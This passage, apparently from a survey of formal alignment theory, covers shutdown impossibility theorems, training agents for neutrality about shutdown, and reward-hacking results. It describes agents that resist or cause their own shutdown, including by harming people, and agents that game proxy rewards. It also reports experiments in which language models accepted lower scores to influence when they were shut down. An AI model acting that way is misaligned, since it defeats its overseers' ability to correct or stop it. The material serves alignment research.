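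### What had to wait for data

This research changed how much anyone could infer about a particular city or car lot, but it left both original calculations intact. The Detroit interviewers measured residents' preferences five years after Schelling's article, but Bruch and Mare published their simulation of what those preferences imply thirty-five years after the article and corrected it two years later. Their mistake concerned what followed from the assumptions, which a model is supposed to settle without data. A published simulation result therefore needs independent checking before anyone treats it like a proof.

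Bond tested Akerlof's model twelve years after it was published, but no study tested both the hidden information and the poor quality of the cars until Emons and Sheldon's, twenty years later. The main difficulty was measuring something that, by assumption, owners knew and buyers couldn't see. Emons and Sheldon could do this because Swiss inspectors had examined cars whether or not their owners wanted to sell.

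Formal alignment theory is roughly where Schelling was in 1971, with a mechanism and some suggestive incidents but no measurements of the agents' goals.

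## Impossibility theorems about shutdown and the axioms that can be given up

An impossibility theorem covers every agent that meets its conditions, regardless of the agent's goals, so it can apply to an agent whose goals nobody has measured. The theorem doesn't establish which condition to give up, so the practical work is to list the conditions and find out what would be lost by dropping each one.

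Theorists have done this most thoroughly for shutdown. They want an agent that defers to shutdown and otherwise does its job well.

### The conditions of 2015

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. Such an agent lets its programmers change it or turn it off, does not deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and builds new agents only if those are corrigible too. To study this in miniature, they looked for a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes, whose average the agent maximizes) for an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted it to meet five conditions:

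- the agent shuts down if someone presses the button;
- it has no incentive to prevent a press;
- it has no incentive to cause one;
- it builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

They rejected the kind of safeguard term LeCun proposed four years later, because an agent penalized for deception would look for methods the penalty doesn't cover, much as the coffee robot could lock the door. They compared adding such a penalty to installing a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns the bread.

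The simplest alternative gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button, and a fixed score c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose undisturbed work is worth 10 and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can give up 1 unit of work to make a press much less or much more likely.

| Action | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
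| Try to prevent a press | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Try to cause a press | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

The agent tries to prevent a button press if c is below 7.75 and to cause one if c is above 10.25. If interfering lowers its utility by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, and if interfering doesn't lower its utility at all, only c = 10 is safe. Soares and colleagues proved that there are always two such thresholds. They thought that an agent that wants the button pressed is especially dangerous if it can't reach the button, because it might do harm to get people to press it.

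Even a perfectly chosen c would not stay right for long, since the value of the agent's work changes whenever it has good or bad luck. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making the agent indifferent to the button. In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, the agent gets a correction term whenever someone presses the button. If U_N is its normal utility, U_S its utility for shutting down and a its first action, the correction is

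f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The agent then expects the same total utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no incentive to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when someone presses the button, because the correction doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards. But it chooses its first action as if a press were impossible, which causes problems.

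Suppose the agent writes the software for some heavy machinery. The project is worth 10 if the software can halt the machines and 10.01 if it can't, and a shutdown that leaves the machines running scores −1,000. The agent picks the software that can't halt them, because the correction term cancels the loss of 1,000. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but Soares and colleagues note that agents using it still act as if they had false beliefs, and so take bad gambles.

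The agent also tries to manage the news. Suppose it gets utility 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 after tails. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the condition against causing a press.

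Soares and colleagues proved that certain utility functions fail to meet their five conditions. They also pointed out a tension between building obedient successors and pursuing the normal goal, and suggested that perhaps no simple combination of the two utilities would work. They did not prove that the five conditions conflict, so a better-designed utility function could still meet all of them.

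### Thornley's three theorems

Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* covers a wider class of agents, because it puts conditions on preferences and does not assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, or a possible life of the agent. A lottery assigns probabilities to trajectories. X ≽ Y means the agent finds X at least as good as Y, X ≻ Y means it strictly prefers X, and X ~ Y means it is indifferent between them.

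Thornley's agent can leave the shutdown button alone (Leave), try to prevent a press (Prevent) or try to cause one (Cause). It expects a press with probability g if it chooses Leave, a lower probability f if it chooses Prevent, and a higher probability h if it chooses Cause. P is the lottery that follows a press, and U is the lottery that follows no press. The First Theorem has six conditions.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
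|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Other available options don't affect a preference | If X ≽ Y given one set of options, then X ≽ Y given every set |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what will follow each action and judges the action by that | Leave = gP + (1 − g)U, with f in place of g for Prevent and h for Cause |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The attempt is neither good nor bad in itself | t ~ t′ if the trajectories differ only in the choice of Leave, Prevent or Cause |
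| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects changes nothing | If X ~ Y and p + q = p′ + q′, then pX + qY + rZ ~ p′X + q′Y + rZ |
| Transitivity | Preferences carry over along a chain | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Better Chances | The agent wants a better chance of what it prefers | For p > q, X ≻ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Y |

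The theorem states that an agent meeting these conditions reliably chooses Prevent if U ≻ P, and Cause if P ≻ U. By Backward Induction, the agent treats the three actions as gambles between P and U. Since the attempt has no value of its own, the agent can compare the gambles by their chances alone. Prevent gives the best chance of U, so by Better Chances an agent that prefers U chooses Prevent. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers P chooses Cause.

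So far, nothing shows that an agent has a preference between U and P. To address this, the Second Theorem keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which requires that X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X for all lotteries X and Y. If an agent that meets these conditions has no preference between X and Y, Completeness implies that it is indifferent between them. If X⁺ ≻ X, then X⁺ ≻ X ~ Y, and Transitivity gives X⁺ ≻ Y. Anything better than one of the two options is therefore better than the other, and the same holds for anything worse.

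Thornley applies this to an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. It can then be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one. In the other 30 or more pairs it prefers one life to the other, and by the First Theorem it would interfere with the button if it faced that choice.

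Thornley concludes that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. But 30 is a count of pairs and, as with the reward functions in the power-seeking theorems, it doesn't show how often an agent will meet each case. A fact-finder that always faced one of the 6 matched pairs would leave the button alone.

One could also hope that interfering is too much trouble. The Third Theorem addresses this with Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness and two further conditions. Pareto Indifference requires the agent to be indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at every timestep and the same time of shutdown. This lets us write a trajectory as a list, so that ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means 6 units, then 2, then a press. Patience requires that the agent will sometimes accept less now for more later. For some positive e,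 k and l, and with all other timesteps unchanged,

⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ ≻ ⟨i, j⟩ ≻ ⟨i + e, j − le⟩

By Completeness, the agent finds ⟨i, j⟩ at least as good as ⟨i, shutdown⟩, or the reverse. If ⟨i, j⟩ is at least as good, then

⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ ≻ ⟨i, shutdown⟩

and the agent will give up e now to keep running. If ⟨i, shutdown⟩ is at least as good, then

⟨i, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨i + e, j − le⟩

and it will give up e now to bring about its shutdown. For example, a useful fact-finder should prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today. If it doesn't mind an idle day before a shutdown, it will also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would cost it tomorrow's 101.

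A more patient agent will give up more reward to block the off-button. In the off-button model, with a 10% chance of a press at each step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 will give up at most 9% of its reward per step to block the button. This maximum rises to 47% at a discount factor of 0.9 and 91% at 0.99.

### Preferential gaps

These proofs rely heavily on completeness. Suppose an agent is indifferent between stopping now and stopping later, and values each at 5. Someone adds a bonus of 1 to stopping later. If the agent leaves the button alone, it stops now with probability 0.9, and its expected value is 5.1. If it resists, it stops now with probability 0.1, and its expected value is 5.9. It will therefore give up as much as 0.8 in expected value to resist, because of a bonus that had nothing to do with shutdown.

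People often lack a preference without being indifferent in this way. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* gives the example of choosing between careers as an accountant and as a clown. Someone may have no preference between them, even after one salary rises by a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If the agent above had such a gap between stopping now and stopping later, the bonus would not make it prefer either.

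He proposes training agents to have a gap between every pair of trajectories of different lengths, where length is the time until someone presses the button. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). The fact-finder would keep its 15 preferences among short trajectories and its 15 among long ones, but lose all its preferences between short and long ones.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent without a preference between two options sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. An agent that lacked a preference between allowing and resisting shutdown would therefore sometimes resist. In practice, neither action guarantees a particular length, so the agent has to choose between lotteries. For these choices, Thornley adds the Timestep Dominance Principle, which requires the agent to prefer X to Y if X offers at least as much expected utility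 given shutdown at each possible timestep, and more given shutdown at at least one of them.

| | Chance of shutdown at step 2 | Total utility if so | Chance of shutdown at step 3 | Total utility if so | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected utility blocks the button here, but one that obeys Timestep Dominance leaves it alone, because Leave is better by 1 no matter when shutdown comes. Thornley expects most cases to be like this, since resisting shutdown uses time and energy that the agent could have spent on its goal.

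Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, derives a similar result from POST and some further conditions. The most important is that an agent with no preference between some prospects will not give anything up to shift probability among them. For example, if you have no preference between the ice cream flavours on a wheel, you won't bribe the seller to bias it. This seems reasonable to expect of a competent agent, but the argument fails without it.

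The argument also depends on resistance using up resources. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site, so Thornley suggests having several ways to shut it down. A harder case is an agent that would treat successful resistance as evidence of its power, and therefore expect to make 10 paperclips afterwards instead of 2. Resisting is then better if shutdown comes late and worse if it comes early, so neither option dominates. Thornley thinks such an agent would put few resources into resisting, which is plausible, but he does not prove it.

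Timestep Dominance also makes agents reckless. Suppose an agent can earn $1 by working, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or $2 by stealing, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. Either way, it earns $1 at each later step until it shuts down. Stealing earns $1 more whenever shutdown comes, so the agent steals. Thornley accepts this because the same payoffs and probabilities apply to an agent that earns $2 if it ignores the shutdown button, or $1 if it spends the other dollar disabling it. An agent that chooses based only on payoffs and probabilities must either steal in the first case or disable the button in the second. Thornley proposes shutting down the agent that steals, which won't resist, and retraining it to dislike stealing.

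### The objection from dominated strategies

Many people who work on alignment expect capable agents to get rid of their preferential gaps. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that agents with incomplete preferences can choose dominated strategies, which leave them worse off by their own standards than another available strategy would.

Suppose an agent has a plan for a long life with two facts. It has no preference between that life and a particular short life, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the short life and a long life with one fact, so it may swap again. Each swap was permissible, but the agent has traded two facts for one. An agent that noticed this could protect itself by completing its preferences, and the argument from POST would then no longer apply to it.

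Sami Petersen, who works with Thornley, replied that an agent can protect itself and keep its gaps, for example by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the long life with two facts, the agent would refuse the long life with one and keep the short life. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past options affect a present choice. Thornley answers that an engineer only needs to know whether an agent can behave this way, and it plainly can.

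This answers the charge that incomplete preferences must lead to waste, but the protection has a drawback, which Petersen and Thornley call trammelling. The agent that gave up two facts now reliably chooses the short life over the long one, as if it preferred to stop early. If it had instead given up a good short life for a long one, it would reliably refuse a worse short life, as if it preferred to stop late. Thornley concedes that an agent facing a wide enough variety of choices would end up behaving as if its preferences were complete, and he leaves open how serious this is.

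He also concedes that an agent has no obvious reason to preserve its gaps, even if it doesn't need to close them. Timestep Dominance might help, because an agent that changes its preferences uses resources and gains nothing at any given length of life. But this protects only an agent that already obeys the principle.

### Training experiments

Thornley's training method puts an agent through the same situation many times, with no memory of earlier rounds, and reduces its reward each time it repeats a length. In the simplest version, the reward is multiplied by λⁿ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and n is the number of earlier choices of that length. With λ = 0.9, the third choice of the same length earns 81% of the usual reward. Without memory, the agent can't alternate between lengths, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length.

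Thornley and co-authors first tried this on very simple agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to neural networks. Some of the agents in that paper collect coins in a small grid world, where stepping on a certain square delays shutdown. The Neutrality score is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length of time before shutdown and 1 if it splits its choices evenly between two lengths. The Usefulness score measures how much of the best possible result for its chosen length the agent achieves.

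In new grid worlds, agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0 on Neutrality and 0.67 or 0.64 on Usefulness, depending on the learning algorithm. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77 on Neutrality and 0.74 on Usefulness with both algorithms. The ordinary agents had done better than the new-reward agents in the training worlds, so random choice may have helped the new-reward agents by preventing them from memorising those worlds.

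Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent can get a perfect Usefulness score while collecting fewer coins than an ordinary agent. If a short run offers at most 1 coin and a long run at most 9, an agent that splits its choices evenly collects 5 on average and still gets a perfect score. An ordinary agent delays shutdown and collects 9. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the average number of coins would better match what people mean by usefulness. But an agent that maximized it would have to prefer longer runs, which is the preference they want to remove. Giving up Completeness in this way therefore means losing coins, and the loss could be large in a job where a useful agent ought to ask for more time.

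The experiments with language models used 2,048 prompts. In a typical prompt, the model can shut down after 50,000 or 100,000 timesteps, and can hand in better or worse work in either case. The model is supposed to vary the shutdown time but always hand in the better work. In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported nearly perfect results for one model. They later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their results, and in October they published new experiments with four models and the options in random order.

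The October version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also tests whether models will accept lower scores to influence when they are shut down, a choice they had not practised. In one prompt, shutdown has a 65% chance of coming early, and a legal summary would score 3 if it does and 9 if it comes late. The model can write a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the time this takes lowers both scores by 2. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but makes the summary worse whether shutdown comes early or late, so the kind of agent Thornley wants would not write it. A further test used prompts where the expected gain was small. The table shows the share of answers in which the model accepted lower scores to influence shutdown.

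| Model | Neutrality with new reward | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, new reward | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.76 | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.65 | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The new reward reduced payment in all four models. Random noise can't easily explain this, because it would push the models towards 50%, and two of them fell below that when the gain was small. The models also still chose to influence shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved the work.

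Even so, every model still paid in about two thirds or more of its answers on the main test. The result for gpt-oss-20b is the most informative. With only eight answers per prompt, even a fair coin would score about 0.90 on Neutrality, so this model's choices between shutdown times were close to random. Yet it paid to influence them three times out of four. Either its lack of preference did not carry over from certain outcomes to lotteries, or it broke the rule against bribing the ice cream seller. Thornley's proof remains valid, but training for POST did not make the models satisfy all of its other premises. The prompts also describe imaginary shutdowns, so they test only a model's stated choices.

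### Giving up other conditions

Designers could instead drop Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation and train an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of the result. An agent that has learned not to block a person's hand may not have learned to avoid misleading arguments, threats or decoy buttons. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh a great opportunity, and the Third Theorem suggests that a patient agent will give up a lot for such an opportunity.

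Thorstad replies that the condition is doubtful once people ask the agent to stop, which never happens in Thornley's model. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about what people want could likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to shut down. It might also take the request as evidence that continuing would be harmful, which is the idea behind the off-switch game. Thornley's worry about training applies here too, because designers would need to know that the agent does care about what people want. But Thorstad is right that the premise that the agent doesn't care can't come from the theorem.

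According to Thornley, Armstrong's indifference method drops Option Set Independence, and it brings back the machinery and the coin. Designers could also give up Patience by rewarding quick results. But an agent with no patience is of little use, and any patience gives it some reason to interfere with the button. Designers would then have to ensure that reaching the button required a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept.

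Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, give up the requirement that the agent not try to cause its own shutdown. They propose an agent whose final goal is to shut down and that does useful work as a means to that end. If the agent escaped control and could reach its shutdown button, it would press it. They describe this as a tripwire, because an agent with dangerous new abilities would use them to turn itself off.

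Such an agent is easy to describe mathematically. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses a 2016 model by Martin and colleagues in which every state has a negative reward except a "death" state, which has a reward of zero. The optimal agent goes there immediately if it can. To get work from it, people have to keep the shutdown button out of its reach until the work is done. The agent may then frighten or harm people into pressing the button, the danger Soares and colleagues described. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it looks. Their proposal replaces an agent that resists shutdown with one that may misbehave to be shut down, which is an improvement if the easiest way for the agent to get the button pressed is to finish its task.

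Thornley concludes from his theorems that nobody should be more confident that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone than that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. This limit holds whatever the agent's goals are, so designers would have to find a solution among agents that violate a condition. He examined the conditions and found none that a designer could clearly give up while keeping the agent both useful and safe to shut down.

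However, an agent can violate one of the conditions and still be unsafe. An agent with circular preferences, for example, violates Transitivity and may still block the shutdown button. Language models may violate several conditions without anyone intending it, since a model whose answer depends on the order of the options has no fixed preference between them. The theorems would not apply to such a model, but it could still accept a loss to delay its shutdown.

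## Proxy rewards and the policies a theorem covers

Under Thornley's theorems, designers have to choose which condition to give up. For a well-known impossibility theorem about reward functions, they should instead check whether the property it rules out is stronger than what they need.

The reward that designers give an agent is usually a proxy for the true reward, which measures what they care about. Reward hacking occurs when the agent does well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. In one racing game, for example, an agent steered its boat in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) wanted to know when a proxy is safe to optimize. They started with the easier question of whether any improvement on the proxy could make the true reward worse, and found that it could for almost every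 proxy.

### What "unhackable" requires

Write P(π) for the expected proxy return of a policy π, and T(π) for its expected true return. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π)

A proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable on a set of policies if they never rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. A tie doesn't count as a reversal, so an unhackable proxy may give the same return to two policies whose true returns differ. Unhackability is uninteresting when the two rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies alike, or when one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return.

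Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because among the eight possible choices of which rooms to clean, a higher proxy score never comes with fewer clean rooms.

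But the second proxy, which is unhackable over the original set of policies, becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both rewards. Cleaning all three rooms 40% of the time, and nothing otherwise, averages 0.8 on the second proxy and 1.2 on the true reward. A robot that switches from this random policy to cleaning just the attic raises its proxy score but lowers its true reward.

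### Why random policies break almost every proxy

An even simpler case has one decision with three outcomes.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a for certain | 0 | 0 |
| b for certain | 9 | 1 |
| c for certain | 10 | 10 |
| a or c with equal chances | 5 | 5 |

Both rewards rank the sure outcomes alike. But moving from the lottery to b raises the proxy from 5 to 9 and cuts the true reward from 5 to 1, so the proxy is hackable. The lottery doesn't have to be even, because any chance of c between 10% and 90% makes it better than b on the true reward and worse on the proxy. If a stays at 0 and c at 10, designers can prevent this disagreement for every such lottery only by giving b a proxy reward of exactly 1, its true reward.

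The general proof depends on the same feature of rewards. Expected return is a sum of the discounted visit counts from the power-seeking theorems (here, one count for each action in each state), weighted by the rewards, so it is linear in those counts. In the example, the visit counts are the probabilities of a, b and c, so each policy is a point in a triangle, and each corner is a policy that makes one outcome certain.

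Policies with the same true return lie on a straight line across the triangle, and the lines for different returns are parallel. The proxy has its own set of parallel lines. If a proxy line crosses a true-reward line inside the triangle, one of the four wedges around the crossing contains policies with a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the policy at the crossing. A small step into that wedge gives a hackable pair. The only way to avoid this is for the two sets of lines to be parallel to each other and for both rewards to increase in the same direction, in which case they rank every policy alike.

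In larger environments, a policy that looks only at the current state can't choose at random once and stick to the result. In a hallway, mixing "always go left" with "always go right" at every step produces an agent that wanders back and forth. Skalse and colleagues get around this problem by proving that small changes in the action probabilities can still move the visit counts in every available direction. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that includes some policy and all small enough variations on it. The set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state, is one example. Over such a set, two unhackable rewards are equivalent unless one of them is trivial.

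### Smaller sets of policies

A good learning algorithm would find a policy that does well on the proxy, but considering only such policies doesn't avoid the result, because the near-optimal policies also include small variations on one another. Take the policies in the example whose proxy return is within 0.1 of the best. A 5% chance of b and a 95% chance of c gives 9.95 on the proxy and 9.55 on the true reward. A 0.8% chance of a and a 99.2% chance of c gives 9.92 on both. The first policy has the higher proxy return but the lower true return, so the proxy and true reward are still a hackable pair on this set. The stakes are now low, though, as every policy in the set has a true return of at least 9.1.

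For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that any reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The result covers deterministic policies, because a finite environment has only finitely many of them. One can find the partner by gradually changing the true reward into its negative. Along the way, the ranking of some pair of policies must reverse, and the two must tie first. The reward at the first tie has not reversed any ranking, so it is unhackable. In the example, lowering b from 1 to 0 produces a tie between a and b.

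*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects an oversight in this theorem. With only two policies, the first tie leaves nothing to rank, so the partner is trivial. The same happens whenever the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. The correction is minor, but the published theorem is false for the smallest sets it was supposed to cover.

If an infinite set of policies doesn't allow variation in every direction, a proxy may be hackable or unhackable on it. Suppose an agent may choose c for certain or any mixture of a and b. The proxy from the table is then unhackable, because raising the probability of b in the mixture increases both rewards, and c scores highest on both. If the agent may instead choose b for certain or any mixture of a and c, the proxy is hackable again.

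Even an unhackable proxy can lead to a bad result. A proxy that gives 0 to a and 10 to both b and c is unhackable over the three sure outcomes. But an agent that maximizes it may choose b, where the true reward is 1, because the proxy doesn't rank c above b.

### A hackable proxy with the right optimum

The proxy in the table has the opposite combination. It is hackable, but its optimum, c, is also the true optimum, so an agent that fully optimizes it does as well as possible. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also note that their definition treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return. An optimizer is unlikely to find such policies; for example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

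Elsewhere the paper goes further and calls learned rewards "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The table shows that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same point about the definition of hackability, noting that it doesn't tell us whether the policy an agent ends up with is beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic. The theorem establishes that a certain pair of policies exists, but it doesn't show that training ever moves from one to the other.

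Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could ignore reversals smaller than some threshold. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for a related problem, in which the reward is correct but the agent plans with a faulty model of its environment. As before, if reversals of any size count, a faulty model ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round in any set with room for variation, unless it ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same return.

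The relaxed version is more informative. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most δ. Let h be 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. If the model and the real environment rank two policies in opposite ways, the gap in at least one of them is no larger than

h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is about 0.8 out of a possible return of 10. With γ = 0.99, it is about 50 out of 100. A 1% error therefore hardly matters over ten steps but could ruin a plan over a hundred.

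### Features the proxy leaves out

Other theorems describe the results of optimization. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a world with several features. People want more of every feature, but the resources for increasing them are limited. The proxy includes only some of the features. For example, the designers of a recommendation system might reward advertising revenue and engagement quality but leave out content diversity and community well-being.

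If the optimization converges, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could move resources from that feature to one that the proxy rewards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it requires that, for any chosen level of utility, a large enough change to the world in any direction either needs more resources than are available or pushes utility below that level. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

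An example in *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, shows how much that proviso matters. The world has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither can fall below 0, and true utility is x + y. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a utility of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at x = 3 and y = 3, where utility is 6, but a gain if it started at x = 2 and y = 2, where utility is 4. Compactness holds in both cases. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would end with a utility of about −5.7, which is worse than either starting point.

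Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, even though proxies can fail under those too. His proposed replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Beauty meets this condition when the world starts at 3 and 3, but not at 2 and 2. Given that optimization drives omitted features to their minimum, the condition almost immediately implies that things end up worse than they began. Anyone applying the theorem to a real system has to defend the condition for that system.

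All these conclusions concern the limit of strong optimization. Neth is clear that they don't establish how soon the harm begins, and a proxy may do a lot of good before then.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a result close to LeCun's 2019 argument that people can update an objective once it causes trouble. In their model, people can keep utility rising by regularly switching the proxy to whichever features matter most at the time. The agent must avoid wasting resources, change the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy, and not interfere with the updates. This solution therefore depends on getting an agent to accept correction, which is the problem the shutdown theorems address.

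### When to stop optimizing

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens as an agent approaches the optimum. Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In one set-up, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the best proxy return it can get after that action and β is the strength of optimization. The table below applies this to the proxy rewards 0, 9 and 10 for a, b and c. It compares the original true rewards with another set that makes b the best outcome.

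| Strength β | Expected true reward if a, b, c are worth 0, 1, 10 | Expected true reward if a, b, c are worth 0, 10, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all equally likely) | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 4 |

The first column of results only rises. The second rises and then falls below its starting point, the pattern expected from Goodhart's law. Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in small grid worlds, trees and random environments, using proxies made by blending the true reward with a second random one. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This is a prevalence claim about the environments and rewards they generated, and nobody has established that real proxies resemble random blends.

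They explain the drop with the same geometry that Skalse and colleagues used. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of the triangle and climbs the proxy as steeply as it can. It moves away from a until it reaches the opposite edge, at about 47% b and 53% c. Along the way, the true reward rises in both versions of the example, to 5.7 in one and 6.8 in the other. The agent then has to turn and follow the edge to c. As it does, the true reward climbs to 10 in one version and falls to 4 in the other.

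A designer who can't tell which version is correct may still know roughly how far apart the proxy and the true reward are. Karwowski and colleagues measure this as the angle between them, ignoring any part of a reward that affects all policies equally. Here the angles are about 50° and 42°. If the designer knows only that the angle is at most θ, they propose stopping when the proxy gain per unit of distance in visit counts falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector (here, after subtracting its average). For 50°, that threshold is about 6. The gain per unit of distance is 7.8 on the first leg and 0.7 on the second, so the agent stops at the turn.

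Stopping there protects the designer if b is the best outcome but gives up 4.3 units of true reward if c is. In the experiments, the rule likewise prevented every drop, but the agents lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) supports a different way of choosing when to stop optimizing. Its theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded and that stronger optimization shifts probability towards higher proxy scores in an orderly way, as the formula with β does. Under these assumptions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization grows stronger. A developer who measures the true reward and sees it rise and then fall therefore knows that more optimization won't raise it again. The theorem's heading,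 "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is too strong, because the first column of results in the table meets the theorem's conditions and has no turning point.

### Staying close to a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider unhackability too strict to be useful and define hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. A reward counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the base policy's behaviour. The proxy is hackable if optimizing it can produce a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

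In one example, an agent controls a few autonomous cars to help regulate traffic, and its proxy reward is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter travel times. An agent that maximizes average speed has its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

If the base policy in the three-outcome example chooses evenly among a, b and c, the proxy's correlation with the original true reward is 0.65. Optimizing the proxy raises the true return from 3.7 to 10, so the proxy isn't hackable in this sense, although it is in Skalse and colleagues' sense. A higher correlation under the base policy doesn't guarantee a better result, because when b is the best outcome, the correlation is 0.75 but optimizing the proxy lowers the true return from 4.7 to 4, which makes the proxy hackable.

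Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much a policy π improves on the base policy B:

(T(π) − T(B))/σ_T ≥ (1/r) × [(P(π) − P(B))/σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here σ_T and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and χ² measures how far π's behaviour departs from the base policy's. It is the ratio of how often π does each thing to how often the base policy does it, averaged over what π does, minus 1.

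For the mixture of 47% b and 53% c, χ² is about 0.5. With the original true rewards, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 1.2 over the base policy, and the actual gain is 2.1. For c alone, χ² is 2, and the theorem guarantees only that the loss is no more than 1.8, though the actual result is a gain of 6.3. The bound is cautious, but a developer can use it during training because the sign of the right-hand side depends on the proxy, the distance from the base policy and r. The agent can maximize the proxy minus a penalty for that distance.

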